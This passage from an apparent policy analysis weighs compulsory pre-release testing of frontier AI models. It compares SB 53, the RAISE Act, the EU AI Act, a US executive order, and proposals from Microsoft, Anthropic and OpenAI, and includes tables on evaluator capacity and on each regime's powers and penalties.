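Parekh observes that the second and fourth of these together come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this drew less attention than the waiting period. Such a requirement would be a large change from SB 53, which does not let the government stop even a release.

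Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but in June it proposed compulsory third-party testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk. Quartz (2026) reports that penalties would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. This would fix the problem of fines that a company can earn back in minutes. A federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that complied with it could still be sued.

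OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They also want shared limits on AI's abilities that rise only as developers prove their safeguards, but Parekh notes that they name no role for government and no means of enforcement.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Voluntary testing misses the developers that most need it, since careless companies can decline. Compulsory testing also removes some of the disadvantage of being careful, because rivals have to wait too. But a government may write a poor test into law and keep using it after the technology has changed. Ziosi describes this as a dilemma over evidence, in which acting early risks entrenching bad policy and acting late leaves society exposed. A law can reduce the problem by fixing the duty to test and the agency's powers while letting the agency update the tests.

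The American experience weakens the case for voluntary arrangements. If the government blocks releases anyway, developers already bear much of the burden of regulation without knowing the rules. Microsoft and Amodei both want a legal process for decisions that officials now seem to make in private.

Evaluators' capacity may matter more than whether the law makes evaluation compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's proposal, would require a CAISI evaluation, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

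Suppose five laboratories each submit a model every two months, at random times. Each test occupies one team for 30 days, and the developer may release the model untested if no team is free to start at once:

| Test teams | Share of models released untested |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 7% |

Testing every model would keep only two and a half teams busy on average, but three teams would still miss more than a quarter of the models because submissions bunch together. If developers had to wait until the test was finished, the shortage would cause delays instead of untested releases. That is safer, but an underfunded agency could then block releases without intending to. A sensible law would fund spare capacity and let the agency extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The institute also suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry,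 because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

**Losing access to foreign models** is a stronger objection in a smaller country than in the United States, because a developer might release a model elsewhere first. If new models came out every 60 days and a national test took 30 days after each foreign release, users there would be one model behind half the time. Their hospitals and banks might also get defensive tools late. Governments can avoid most of this delay by testing before the foreign release or accepting each other's results, and Microsoft recommends common standards for that purpose. Accepting the American review's results will be difficult, because a foreign regulator cannot rely on a classified test whose results it may never see.

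Compulsory testing may benefit large firms. A test that costs $5 million is 1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one with $50 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly distrusts Amodei's role because his company is asking to slow a race it is currently winning. Microsoft also has less to lose from rules aimed at the strongest models than the companies that build them. These interests are a reason for legislators not to rely on any one company's draft of the rules, but they don't show that testing is a bad idea. Exempting small developers would reduce the cost but create another gap, since a small laboratory could build something dangerous. It would be better to base the testing requirement on a model's abilities and subsidise the tests for firms that cannot afford them.

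**Disclosure without the power to stop a release** has some value. Customers can choose a safer product, staff can compare the published framework with what the company does, and courts can use the documents after an accident. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. These safeguards work best when harm is visible and reversible. If its own framework allowed it, a developer could publish an accurate report of a grave risk and release the model the same day, and nobody in California would have the power under SB 53 to prevent it.

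The arguments seem to favour compulsory testing of new frontier models by testers the developer does not choose, with published criteria and a power to delay release, with a right for the developer to appeal. Routine changes are too numerous to test this way. The EU makes developers reassess a model before a change that weakens its safety case. That looks more practical for routine changes, if outsiders audit a sample of those that developers judged too minor to need reassessment.

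The two tables compare the position in December 2026 and the main proposals.

| Instrument | Covers | Before release | Who checks | Time they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer models with advanced cyber abilities | Give the government access before other trusted partners | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Have four layers of controls and audits | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Not stated |
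| SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Publish a framework and a transparency report | The developer; the attorney general enforces | Not stated |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | The developer; a state office oversees | Not stated |
| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10^25 operations on the EU market | Assess and reduce risks; report to the AI Office | The developer, outside evaluators, AI Office | 20 working days or more for most tests, as guidance |
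| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Providers and users of AI for listed purposes | Show that the system meets the standards | Usually the provider | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | No developer by statute | Nothing specific to frontier models | AI Security Institute, by agreement | By agreement |
| Microsoft's proposal | The most advanced models | Undergo government testing | Government, independent evaluators, developer | Not stated |
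| Amodei's proposal | Frontier models | Assess risks and undergo outside testing | Agencies or licensed testers, embedded evaluators | No test period; a separate wait before AI research |

| Instrument | Can anyone block release? | Internal use | Later changes | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not under the order, but the government has done so | Not covered | No published rule | No penalty in the order |
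| White House Accord | Nobody outside the company | Training covered | Controls continue, with no set trigger | No legal penalty |
| SB 53 | No | Framework and regular summaries | New report if substantially modified | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Not beforehand; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later | Partly, through the Code | New assessment if the safety case weakens | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
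| EU high-risk rules | A system that fails the standards cannot lawfully go on sale | Covers an organisation's own listed uses | New assessment if substantially modified | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| United Kingdom | No specific power | Not covered | Not covered | None specific to frontier models |
| Microsoft's proposal | Yes, through graduated powers | Limits on autonomous AI research | Monitoring and a safety brake | Not stated |
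| Amodei's proposal | Yes, including training runs | Covered from the start of training or use | Evaluators stay inside the company | Revenue-based fines in Anthropic's June plan |
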